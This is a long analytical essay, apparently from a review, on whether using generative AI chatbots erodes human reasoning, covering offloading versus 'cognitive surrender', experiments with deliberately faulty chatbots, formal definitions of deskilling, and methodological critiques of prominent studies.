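They did need to know what had been proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how a statement can go wrong, using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write it in Lean allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, which makes the statement false, because 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still accepts the statement as properly written, so a person or another program has to check it against what Fermat meant. Lean would reject any proof of this false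 version, but if a misstatement happened to be true, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Xena reports that of 290 AI-generated results that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI had never said that it did. Some theorems require reading thousands of lines of definitions just to understand the formal statement. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had vetted it.

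Of the three stages, Lean checks the transformation. People still had to make sure that the input matched what they meant, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the proof's new ideas, which is part of interpreting the output. Mechanical checking makes delegating a proof more like using a calculator, because the transformation becomes dependable while the other two stages still need someone who understands the subject.

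This works because mathematicians have agreed exactly on what counts as a proof. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such standard. A program can check the algebra of an exponential or logistic model, but not whether the pond will run out of food. If someone wrote a formal argument for changing jobs, a computer could confirm that the conclusion follows, but people would still disagree about whether the premises are true and what they leave out. Software tests cover only the cases someone thought to test, and a forecast can be scored only after the event. It is often worth having a second AI review the first one's work, but it may make the same mistakes, and if the two disagree, the user still has to decide between them.

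### It depends how people use it

Voinea and colleagues offer the best defence of the calculator comparison, though they accept most of these differences. They think the comparison is insufficient but not exactly wrong, and observe that both tools can support or undermine learning depending on how people use them. In their example, one teacher gives no guidance and marks an essay for structure and fluency, so a lightly edited chatbot essay can score well. Another sets the same essay but has students explain how they chose their angle, write the key sections in their own words and check at least one of the chatbot's claims. They also cite a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, in which students who revised AI-generated drafts showed stronger critical thinking than students who wrote entirely on their own.

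This defence rules out the claim that generative AI erodes reasoning no matter how people use it. But calculator users got a good division of labour automatically, whereas with a chatbot someone has to choose it. People choose partly by weighing the effort. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises research in which people decided strategically whether to verify AI output, depending on how difficult the task and the AI's explanation were.

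*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a rational worker who weighs whether to delegate a task and how much effort to spend verifying the result. In the model, arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour, and some workers delegate more and check less than is good for their employer, even though they are not biased. If real people behave like this, a slight loss of checking skill could tip someone from checking carefully to hardly checking, which would leave them with even less practice. This prediction still needs testing.

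The order in which people learn and delegate may also matter with AI, as *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) holds it does with calculators. Osano recommends that students build a skill before they delegate it to AI, and delegate only as much as they can verify. Osano leaves open whether this order is necessary or only reflects how mathematics has been taught.

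## Using a tool for a step, and accepting its conclusion

A person choosing between a fixed-rate and a variable-rate mortgage can ask a chatbot what the monthly payments would be at different interest rates, and then decide. Or they can ask which mortgage to take and follow the recommendation. Both save mental work, so both are cognitive offloading in the broad sense psychologists now use, but in the second case the person hands over the decision as well as the arithmetic.

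Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides the person's own intuition and deliberation. They reserve "offloading" for strategically handing over a limited task. In their account, someone who offloads begins to reason, gets something from the AI and goes on reasoning with it, whereas someone who surrenders glances at the problem, gets an answer from the AI and never starts to deliberate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the distinction by whether the AI's output supports or replaces the user's judgement.

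The philosopher Duncan Pritchard distinguishes using a tool for a step from accepting its conclusion by who controls the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws on his article *Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will* (2026) for the point that people who offload keep the "executive cognitive process". The student who splits a bill with a calculator keeps control, while one who pastes a word problem into a chatbot and copies out the solution gives it up. Control comes in degrees, though. Even the student who copies has decided to ask, and what to ask, but has given up deciding whether to believe the answer.

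Automation bias is an older idea. Romero quotes a definition of it as people's tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct. It leads to errors, as when a pilot misses a fault because no alarm sounded, or follows a wrong instruction that the other instruments contradict. Shaw and Nave define surrender by how someone reaches an answer, so a person could surrender to an accurate chatbot without making a mistake. When the chatbot is wrong, surrender is hard to tell from automation bias, because in both cases the person accepts a bad recommendation.

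People who trust an expert may also accept a conclusion they could not have reached alone. But a home buyer who follows a mortgage adviser's recommendation knows it came from the adviser, and usually has some reason to think the adviser competent, such as a qualification. Shaw and Nave worry that people who surrender to AI may not know when or why they have deferred to it, and may come to believe its reasoning is their own. By this standard, people can trust a chatbot without surrendering to it if they know they are relying on it and have good evidence that it is reliable on that kind of question.

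### Three experiments with a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, and registered their predictions in advance. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers that includes the bat-and-ball problem. Most had OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o built into the survey. They could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

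In the first experiment, 121 people worked without a chatbot and 238 had one, which they opened on slightly more than half of the questions. In the second, with 485 people, about half had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. In both later experiments, everyone had the chatbot on all but one question, which was placed at random and served as the comparison.

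| Percentage of answers that were right | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Except in the second experiment, the chatbot columns include questions on which people never opened the chatbot. In that experiment, the columns cover only people who used it at least twice, which makes the chatbot's effect look larger.

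In the first experiment, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points and a faulty one lowered it by 14 (Shaw and Nave give 15). People who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

People with a chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0 out of 100, against 65.3 for people without one. Those who happened to face more faulty answers were not significantly less confident. Access to the chatbot raised confidence by nearly 12 points but accuracy by only about 5, to roughly 51%, because the chatbot was right about half the time.

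Time pressure made people less accurate with or without the chatbot. It did not make them consult the chatbot more, and Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that it made them worse at telling good advice from bad. When the chatbot was correct, regular users with 30 seconds per question did much better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot.

Financial rewards and feedback made people more critical of the chatbot's answers. Those who consulted it still accepted most of its wrong answers, but they rejected 42.3% of them, up from 20.0%, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and feedback together, so the results don't show which one helped.

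People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender their judgment to it. Across the three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who scored well on a short intelligence test were less affected by whether the chatbot was right. These two traits were less consistent predictors than trust, and in the second experiment neither significantly predicted who would follow the chatbot's advice.

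### Was it irrational to rely on the chatbot?

Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people's readiness to surrender was "pretty shocking". Yet having the chatbot helped them on average, even though it was wrong about half the time. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the chatbot is right. Using Shaw and Nave's rounded figures, access adds 25 points on those questions and costs 15 on the rest, so it raises average accuracy when

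25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) > 0.

That simplifies to 40*p* > 15, or *p* > 0.375. For these people and these puzzles, a chatbot that is right more than 37.5% of the time is better than no chatbot.

This is the break-even point for having a chatbot available. People opened it only about half the time, so if an unopened chatbot makes no difference, the gain and the loss from consulting it were both roughly twice as large. The break-even point for consulting it is therefore almost the same.

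The chatbot could help people even when it was right less often than they were on their own, because they did not copy it blindly. Someone who copied every answer would be right exactly as often as the chatbot, so they would benefit only if it were right more than 45.8% of the time, the rate for people working alone.

The break-even point is higher for people who do better unaided. With rewards and feedback, people got 64.2% right without the chatbot. Correct chatbot answers raised that score by 16.8 points and wrong ones lowered it by 18.7, so the chatbot had to be right about 53% of the time to break even.

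Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender "is not inherently irrational". Their participants did not know about the hidden instructions, so anyone who had found chatbots reliable on short puzzles had good reason to expect this one to be reliable too.

The experiments show that people using a chatbot make errors they could have avoided. Because Shaw and Nave assigned people to groups at random, those with a chatbot would presumably have got about 46% of the questions right without it. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 31.5% right, a drop of nearly a third. On the questions they would otherwise have got right, they either didn't work out the answer themselves or did so and then accepted the chatbot's answer instead.

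People followed four out of five of the chatbot's wrong answers, but this figure overstates its influence because many people would have made the same mistake without it. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the intuitive one, and people without a chatbot got more than half the questions wrong.

This also affects how Shaw and Nave measure surrender. They count it as surrender when people consult a faulty chatbot and give its wrong answer, and as offloading when people correctly override it. Across the three experiments, 73.2% of these cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong. But this measure doesn't distinguish someone who thought hard and found the wrong answer convincing from someone who never thought at all. Meyer and Frederick's work on the bat-and-ball problem suggests that many people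 think and still get it wrong.

The experiments also don't show that people accept answers more readily because they come from AI. No group got the same answers from a friend or a printed answer sheet, so people may accept any plausible advice they are given. When Fabio and colleagues labelled answers to similar problems "ChatGPT" or "Computer", the label made no significant difference. Shaw and Nave do treat AI as distinct, describing it as "System 3", a third kind of thinking alongside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that it is now as influential as the other two.

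### Rigged answers and ordinary use

A good chatbot is wrong far less than half the time on short puzzles. Its errors are more common on obscure or ambiguous questions, where users are also less able to spot them. Rare errors may also be harder to notice because people stop expecting them. On the other hand, people outside a laboratory often care about the answer and can look elsewhere. They may also learn what a chatbot is bad at over months of use, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants had one session.

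Their puzzles also gave people little reason to say "I don't know", which is often the sensible response to a hard question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this response in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and used a model that answered almost all of the questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. When no money was at stake, people with AI gave the right answer 9.2% of the time, against 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100, against 29.6 for people without it. In the last experiment, the AI's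 answer appeared automatically, and people still almost never declined.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Anyone who thinks an AI is usually right should answer more often, and more confidently, after seeing its answer. The loss of right answers is more worrying, because some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. That is unusual, because people normally give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it.

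When each right answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one cost 10 cents, people asked the AI less often and got more answers right, though they still rarely declined to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI affected people's willingness to use their judgement, not their capacity to use it. Shaw and Nave's results with rewards and feedback are consistent with this. These findings are a good reason not to treat surrender as evidence that people have lost an ability. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

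TIME describes an experiment closer to office work, in which researchers at the universities of Chicago and Toronto asked participants to analyse documents and argue critically about them. Having AI from the start improved participants' work when they had too little time, but made it worse when they had enough, partly because they remembered less and stuck to the model's initial framing. Those who turned to AI after thinking the issue through engaged more deeply with opposing views.

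In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of these tasks. They were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they had more confidence in their own. Overall, they felt that critical thinking took less effort with AI than without it.

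Much of the critical thinking participants described was checking the AI's output. A teacher noticed that a picture she had generated for a lesson on hand washing had no soap dispensers, so she changed her request. A job seeker looked at the websites of companies the AI had listed and found that they had no such role. In all, 114 participants described comparing the AI's output with outside sources, and 23 described checking the sources it cited. Reasons for not thinking critically included time pressure, believing it wasn't part of the job, and not knowing the subject well enough to improve the answer.

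The survey is limited by its reliance on people's own accounts of their thinking. Lee and colleagues first showed participants examples of critical thinking, which helped them recognise it but may also have encouraged them to report it. People who don't notice that they accepted an AI's answer uncritically can't report it. The link with confidence could arise because trust in AI makes people careless, or because people trust it most on routine tasks that need little checking. Unedited AI text isn't proof of carelessness either, since, as Lee and colleagues point out, someone may have read it critically and decided not to change it. The survey did not test what anyone could do without AI, so it is not evidence that their critical thinking got worse.

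### Is anything lost by deferring to a better reasoner?

If an AI reasons better than its user about some kind of question, the user may do better to accept its conclusion. People already defer to doctors, and patients who diagnosed themselves instead would usually be worse off.

A person can be right much more often by deferring to an AI that is more accurate than they are. Suppose the AI gets 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, the person gets 80% right, and their errors are independent. The AI will be right and the person wrong on 19% of the questions (0.95 × 0.20), and the reverse will happen on 4% (0.05 × 0.80). So when they disagree, the AI will be right 19 times out of 23. Always deferring would raise the person's accuracy from 80% to 95%.

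One objection to deferring is that it gives people correct beliefs without understanding. Someone who learns from a chatbot that the ball costs 5 cents may still be unable to work out the price of the bagel in the similar problem. A defender of deference can reply that nobody has time to understand everything, and that a chatbot can explain its answer as often as the user likes. That is true, but people who surrender don't work through the explanations, so the explanations don't help them.

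How much understanding matters also depends on the question. Few patients need to know how an antibiotic works. But a patient choosing between a longer life and milder side effects needs to understand the options well enough to know which they prefer, and the doctor's greater medical knowledge doesn't settle that. Cosmos Institute's *On the Noble Uses of AI* describes a patient who evaluates medical research she didn't find herself and takes her questions to her doctor, who makes the decision. She defers to the doctor but still thinks about what is at stake.

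Deferring to AI can also blur responsibility for a decision. A manager who dismisses an employee owes them a reason, and "the AI recommended it" is a weak one. People who rely on human experts have the same problem, and they usually deal with it by taking responsibility for whom they trust. We normally blame a company director for hiring an unqualified accountant, but not for missing an error that only another accountant could have spotted. The same could apply to AI, as long as people know that they are deferring and have grounds for it. Shaw and Nave worry that people who surrender may not know they are deferring. A chatbot also can't be held to account as a doctor can, by losing a licence.

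Trying to catch an excellent reasoner's occasional errors can do more harm than good, although people who always defer will never catch any. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. If they rejected answers at the same rates from a chatbot that was right 99% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers they would reject about 2 of the 10 wrong ones and 72 of the 990 right ones. That would be worthwhile only if missing an error did more than about 36 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. People would probably reject fewer answers from such a reliable chatbot, but then they might catch even fewer of its errors.

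So the possibility of rare failures justifies checks that are good at picking out errors, especially where a mistake could kill someone, but not second-guessing a better reasoner about everything. A pharmacist looking for dangerous drug interactions is one such check.

People also need judgement to decide when to defer. Pritchard told the UCI School of Humanities that people will make much better use of what AI provides if they retain their "intellectual virtues", a term philosophers use for traits such as curiosity and intellectual humility. Deferring on one question may do very little harm. Neither these experiments nor Lee and colleagues' survey measured lasting effects on ability, so they don't show whether deferring on nearly everything weakens that judgement.

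## What it means for reasoning to erode, and how to measure it

Suppose someone has had a chatbot write all her letters of complaint, to airlines, landlords and the council, for two years. A friend remarks that AI has eroded her ability to argue a case. The friend could mean any of five things:

1. She puts less effort into each letter.
2. She remembers less of what her letters say.
3. When she has to write one herself, she gives up sooner, although she could finish it.
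4. She never learned to argue a case, because the chatbot wrote the letters she would have learned from.
5. She used to argue a case well and now can't, even when she tries hard.

"Erode" normally means "wear away", so it clearly fits only the loss of an ability someone once had. Deskilling is losing a skill because a tool has taken over its use. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the practice that would have built it. Someone who never learned to argue a case has lost no ability, but never-skilling can still erode a whole society's reasoning as people who can argue a case retire and are replaced by people who can't. The remedies may differ too, since practice may be enough to restore a lost skill, but someone who never had it needs teaching.

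Most people use tools to save effort, and putting in less effort is not a loss of ability. Forgetting what a letter said is a problem for someone who has to defend it at a hearing, but it doesn't mean that their memory is getting worse. Reduced effort and forgetting could both eventually lead to deskilling, because people keep up skills by practising them, but a study that finds either one has not shown that deskilling has occurred.

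Giving up sooner is harder to classify, because a test score alone doesn't distinguish people who stop trying from people who lack the skill. Paying for right answers can help separate the two, since payment can make people try harder but can't give them a skill they lack. Shaw and Nave's participants caught more of the chatbot's errors when they had rewards and feedback, so at least some of them could probably spot the errors all along. If people became permanently unwilling to think hard, it would be fair to call that "erosion", though they would have lost a habit rather than an ability.

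### Four effects of using AI

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes a formal definition of deskilling. The definition is meant for people such as doctors, who repeatedly make the same kind of decision, with or without an algorithm's recommendation. Their performance can depend on whether they have assistance now and whether they had it before, which gives four situations to compare.

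Imagine an insurance company whose assessors judge whether claims are genuine. Suppose that after six months their average scores out of 100 would be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Without AI today | With AI today |
|---|---|---|
| No AI on any earlier claim | 70 | 80 |
| AI on every earlier claim | 64 | 78 |

Write *Y*(past, now) for the average score, with 1 for assistance and 0 for none. *Y*(0, 1) is then the score of assessors who use AI for the first time today, which is 80. In this simplified notation, Wang and Baiocchi's four effects are:

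| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect, δ (delta) | *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation effect, Δ (capital delta) | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1) | 78 − 80 = −2 |
| Global effect, τ (tau) | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Skilling effect, λ (lambda) | *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0) | 64 − 70 = −6 |

The immediate effect is how AI changes the work of people who have never used it before. The habituation effect is how their assisted work changes as they get used to it. Adding the two gives the global effect, the difference between always having AI and never having it. The skilling effect is how past AI use changes the work people do when they no longer have AI.

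In this example, the company's assessors do better work with AI than they would have without it, but they have become worse at doing the job unaided. A company that measured only τ would find the 8-point gain and miss the 6-point loss. It couldn't calculate the loss from the other three effects either. If the assessors had scored 76 instead of 64 after losing access, λ would be +6 (which Wang and Baiocchi call "upskilling") and the other three effects would be the same.

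If the company switched the AI off for a day to see how much it helps, the test would overstate the benefit. Scores would fall by 14 points, from 78 to 64, but assessors who had never used the AI would score 70. The AI has therefore added 8 points, and the other 6 are what the assessors lost by using it. This kind of test makes a tool that deskills its users look more valuable than one that doesn't.

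The habituation effect is easy to confuse with deskilling, because both develop with repeated use. A negative Δ means that people's assisted work has got worse, but they might still do well without the AI. They may have started accepting whatever it recommends, or they may have grown tired of its recommendations and begun to ignore good ones. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people to find out which. Assisted work can also improve with use, when an unfamiliar tool makes people's work worse until they learn to use it. In that case, they should practise before using it on real decisions.

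All four effects compare people at the same point in time, which matters because people also change for other reasons. Suppose AI's benefit to the assessors was 12 points on their first day, before any habituation. It has since fallen to 8, but habituation explains only 2 of those 4 points. The other 2 come from the immediate effect, which has dropped from 12 to 10, perhaps because assessors without AI have become better at the job and so have less to gain from AI.

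A negative λ, which Wang and Baiocchi treat as a sign of deskilling, can equally be a sign of never-skilling, because λ is the difference between how people do after using AI and how they would have done without it, not the change from how they did at the start. If the assessors were experienced and all scored 70 six months ago, those who used AI have lost 6 points. If they were trainees who all scored 60, those who used AI have gained 4 points but would have gained 10 by working unaided. To tell the two apart, researchers also need people's scores from before they began using AI.

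λ is also an average, and it applies to one task. A value of −6 could mean that everyone got slightly worse, or that half the assessors improved by 4 points while the other half fell by 16. And assessors who got worse at spotting fraud might have become better at explaining their decisions.

### A trial that could measure the skilling effect

Nobody can observe the same assessor both after six months with AI and after the same six months without it, but researchers can compare randomly assigned groups. The simplest way to estimate λ is to have half the assessors work with AI for six months and the other half work without it, then test everyone without AI. The calculator studies that took calculators away for the final test made much the same comparison.

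Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate trial, which they call a stepped double wedge, to estimate all four effects at several points in time. It randomly assigns some people to have AI throughout and some never to have it. Others start using it at different times, and the rest begin with it and lose it at different times. To estimate λ in the fourth month, researchers take the average score of people who have just lost AI and subtract the average score of people who have not yet had it. To estimate δ, they subtract that same average from the average score of people who have just started using AI.

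This trial needs more participants because it spreads them over many groups. A company that only wants to know τ can estimate it more efficiently by comparing people who always have AI with people who never do. Another common method is to decide at random, for each claim, whether to show the AI's recommendation. That makes the problem worse, because assessors then judge the "unassisted" claims after using AI on others. If AI has weakened their skills, it has also lowered the comparison scores. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this method gives a biased estimate of the global effect if people's results steadily improve or steadily worsen with more prior AI use.

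Few trials of algorithmic assistance have examined how people's behaviour changes over repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, more than half of them in medicine, and found only 51 that did. Those 51 did not necessarily test people after taking the assistance away.

Even a good estimate of λ would not show how long the loss lasts, because λ is defined for the first decision after people lose the AI. Someone who has driven an automatic car for ten years may stall a manual one on the first morning and drive it well by the end of the week. In the stepped double wedge, people who lose AI go without it for the rest of the trial, so researchers could follow their later scores to see whether they recover.

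The formal framework also doesn't cover chatbots, because it assumes that the algorithm makes a single recommendation and doesn't change during the trial. Wang and Baiocchi say the same concepts apply to generative AI, but a trial would be harder to run. The developer might replace the model halfway through, and people in the group without AI could open a chatbot on their phones.

### Gerlich's survey

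The two best-known studies behind the claim that AI erodes reasoning appeared in 2025, and neither estimates λ. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that early studies of AI "do not establish persistent decline after assistance is removed".

One of the two, *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), is a survey of 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media. Those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. Gerlich reports a correlation of −0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. A further analysis suggested that heavier users scored lower partly because they offloaded more of their thinking.

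The scores appear to come from self-ratings rather than a test of reasoning. Gerlich describes drawing on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which does test reasoning. But all eight critical-thinking questions in the published questionnaire ask people to rate themselves, for example on how often they compare sources and how confident they are that they can recognise fake news. Someone who thinks carelessly without realising it could score well.

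The questionnaire also gives virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as its examples of AI tools, and measures offloading with questions about Google and smartphones. So the results are not specifically about generative AI.

Several other explanations could account for the correlation:

- People who find reasoning difficult may turn to AI more, as Dolan (2025) points out in *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*.
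- Younger participants used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower. They might have given themselves lower ratings even if AI didn't exist, because they have had less practice at weighing evidence.
- More educated participants used AI less and rated their critical thinking higher. Gerlich adjusted for education in one analysis, but the published coefficients do not include age.
- Four of the eight critical-thinking questions ask how people treat information or recommendations from AI. Someone who distrusts AI will probably use it less and question it more, which produces a negative correlation even if they reason no better than anyone else.

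The analysis of offloading doesn't rule out other explanations. The same correlations would fit equally well if weak critical thinking led people to offload more, and offloading led them to use more AI.

The published figures also have problems. One table gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.68, and another gives it as −0.49. For AI use and offloading, the two figures are 0.72 and 0.89. In September 2025, Gerlich published a *Correction* (2025) that replaced a table that had duplicated another one. He said the conclusions were unaffected, but did not address the conflicting correlations. The replacement table covers how often people do things that require deep thought, yet its figure for the variation due to education still matches the one for critical thinking to the first decimal place, which is very unlikely for two different measures.

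Gerlich told Dolan that the study shows "correlations rather than direct causation". His article goes further and concludes that high AI use "negatively impacts critical thinking". The participants chose how much AI to use, so even with accurate figures and a real test of reasoning, the survey could not have shown how they would have reasoned without it.

A more careful survey has the same limitation. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, questioned 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Those who trusted generative AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand their coursework and less critical thinking. Previous experience with AI didn't protect them, and students who were confident with computers were more affected.

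Choudhuri and colleagues distinguish a student who uses AI to get past one difficult problem from one who becomes generally unwilling to think problems through. They worry that students will start work without ever having formed the habits of thought that earlier generations built through practice, which would be a form of never-skilling. They suggest a cycle in which using AI weakens these habits and weaker habits lead to more AI use. But they surveyed students only once, so they couldn't observe a cycle. The students also reported how they study, not what they can do unaided.

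### Brain recordings of essay writers

The other well-known study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), is an experiment with 54 people in three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with neither. Everyone wrote in three 20-minute sessions, spread over several months, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, meaning how closely the signals at different electrodes were related.

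They reported that connectivity was weakest in the ChatGPT group, whose members also felt the least ownership of their essays. Margondai and colleagues report that 83% of ChatGPT users in the first session could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

These results concern effort and memory during the task. We would expect people who had ChatGPT write much of an essay to work less hard on it, and remember it less well, than people who wrote every sentence. Their weaker sense of ownership may be accurate, since they wrote less of the essay. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) make this point in a published *Comment on* the study, and add that weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or shifts in attention rather than less engagement.

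A fourth session came closer to measuring λ. Eighteen participants returned, and those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, while those who had written unaided now used it. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the former ChatGPT users still showed weaker connectivity than people who had written unaided. Most claims of lasting harm are based on this result.

In the notation above, the former ChatGPT users were in the situation *Y*(1, 0). Estimating λ also requires *Y*(0, 0), from people who had always written unaided and did so again in the same session. The study had no such group, because everyone who returned from the unaided group switched to ChatGPT. The unaided group's earlier sessions are not a good substitute, because in the fourth session people wrote on topics they had already written about, which may have taken less effort. The result for the former ChatGPT users was also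 about brain signals, while λ is about how well people perform.

The study was also small. Stanković and colleagues calculate that it would have needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept a less strict target of 80%, which would take about 100 participants by the same method. With 54 participants, the study had roughly even odds. The fourth session had a third as many people, so it was even less likely to detect such an effect.

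The analysis of the recordings is hard to assess, too. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without explaining clearly how they chose the pairs. Even with no real differences, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 false positives. The researchers mention correcting for this, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell whether they did so consistently.

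The paper's results on memory in the fourth session are also contradictory. One part reports that people who had switched away from ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than those who had switched to it, and another part reports the opposite. Across the experiment, search-engine users quoted their essays about as well as people who had no tool. This counts against the idea that any outside help weakens memory of an essay, though having ChatGPT write it might still do so.

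Kosmyna has been more cautious than many people who cite her study. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports her warning against overinterpreting it, and she said of the long-term questions, "We don't have any of these answers in this paper." *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission, still cites her study and Gerlich's to support "AI-induced thinking atrophy". It concedes that her study is small and that Gerlich's can't establish causation.

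Kosmyna and colleagues' term "cognitive debt" suggests more than they measured. Oertel and colleagues trace the metaphor to the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared releasing immature code to taking on debt because it saves time now but causes trouble later. They note that other researchers use "cognitive debt" to mean a software team's loss of a shared understanding of its own code. In Cunningham's sense, essay writers would be in debt only if they later wrote or reasoned worse without ChatGPT than if they had never used it.

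Newer studies test people after AI is no longer available. In some randomised experiments, such as one that Cramer (2026) describes in *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, people lose an AI assistant partway through a set of problems. An observational study looked at doctors who performed colonoscopies without AI after their clinics had introduced it.

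## Whether people lose abilities they had

A study of whether people lose an ability has to recruit people who had it and test them without AI. Most adults learned to add and multiply fractions at school, so fractions are a reasonable skill to test. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, two on fractions and one on reading. In all three, people who had just used a chatbot did worse without it than people who had worked alone from the start.

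### Ten minutes with GPT-5

In the first experiment, 354 people each faced 15 fraction problems, starting with sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 and progressing to problems with three steps. For the first 12, the researchers gave 191 randomly chosen participants access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. They had supplied it with each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". They then removed it, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The instructions had mentioned that the chatbot would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on right answers.

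The chatbot group solved 57% of those last three problems, while the others solved 73%. The chatbot group also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%.

The 16-point gap is probably too large, because the researchers removed many of the weakest people from the group working alone but almost none from the group with the chatbot. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass by copying GPT-5's answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 41 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with the chatbot. If everyone removed would have got all three final problems wrong, including them would leave both groups at about 55%, with no gap. That assumption is extreme, but the possibility makes the first experiment weak evidence by itself.

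Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in a second experiment, with 667 people. Everyone began with three easy problems and no help, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. This rule and the attention check removed similar shares of the two groups, 12% and 13%. The comparison group also got a sidebar showing worked solutions they had already seen. Both the sidebar and the chatbot disappeared before the final three problems.

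With these changes, the gap shrank to 6 points, or roughly one fewer right answer for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

The third experiment gave 201 people practice questions for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each question had two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether competitive video gaming is a sport, and asked how the author of one would respond to the other. People did five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. The researchers counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.

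| Percentage of the last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (fractions) | 57 | 73 | 20 | 11 |
| Second experiment (fractions) | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Third experiment (reading) | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

After the second experiment, people in the chatbot group reported how they had used it. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group.

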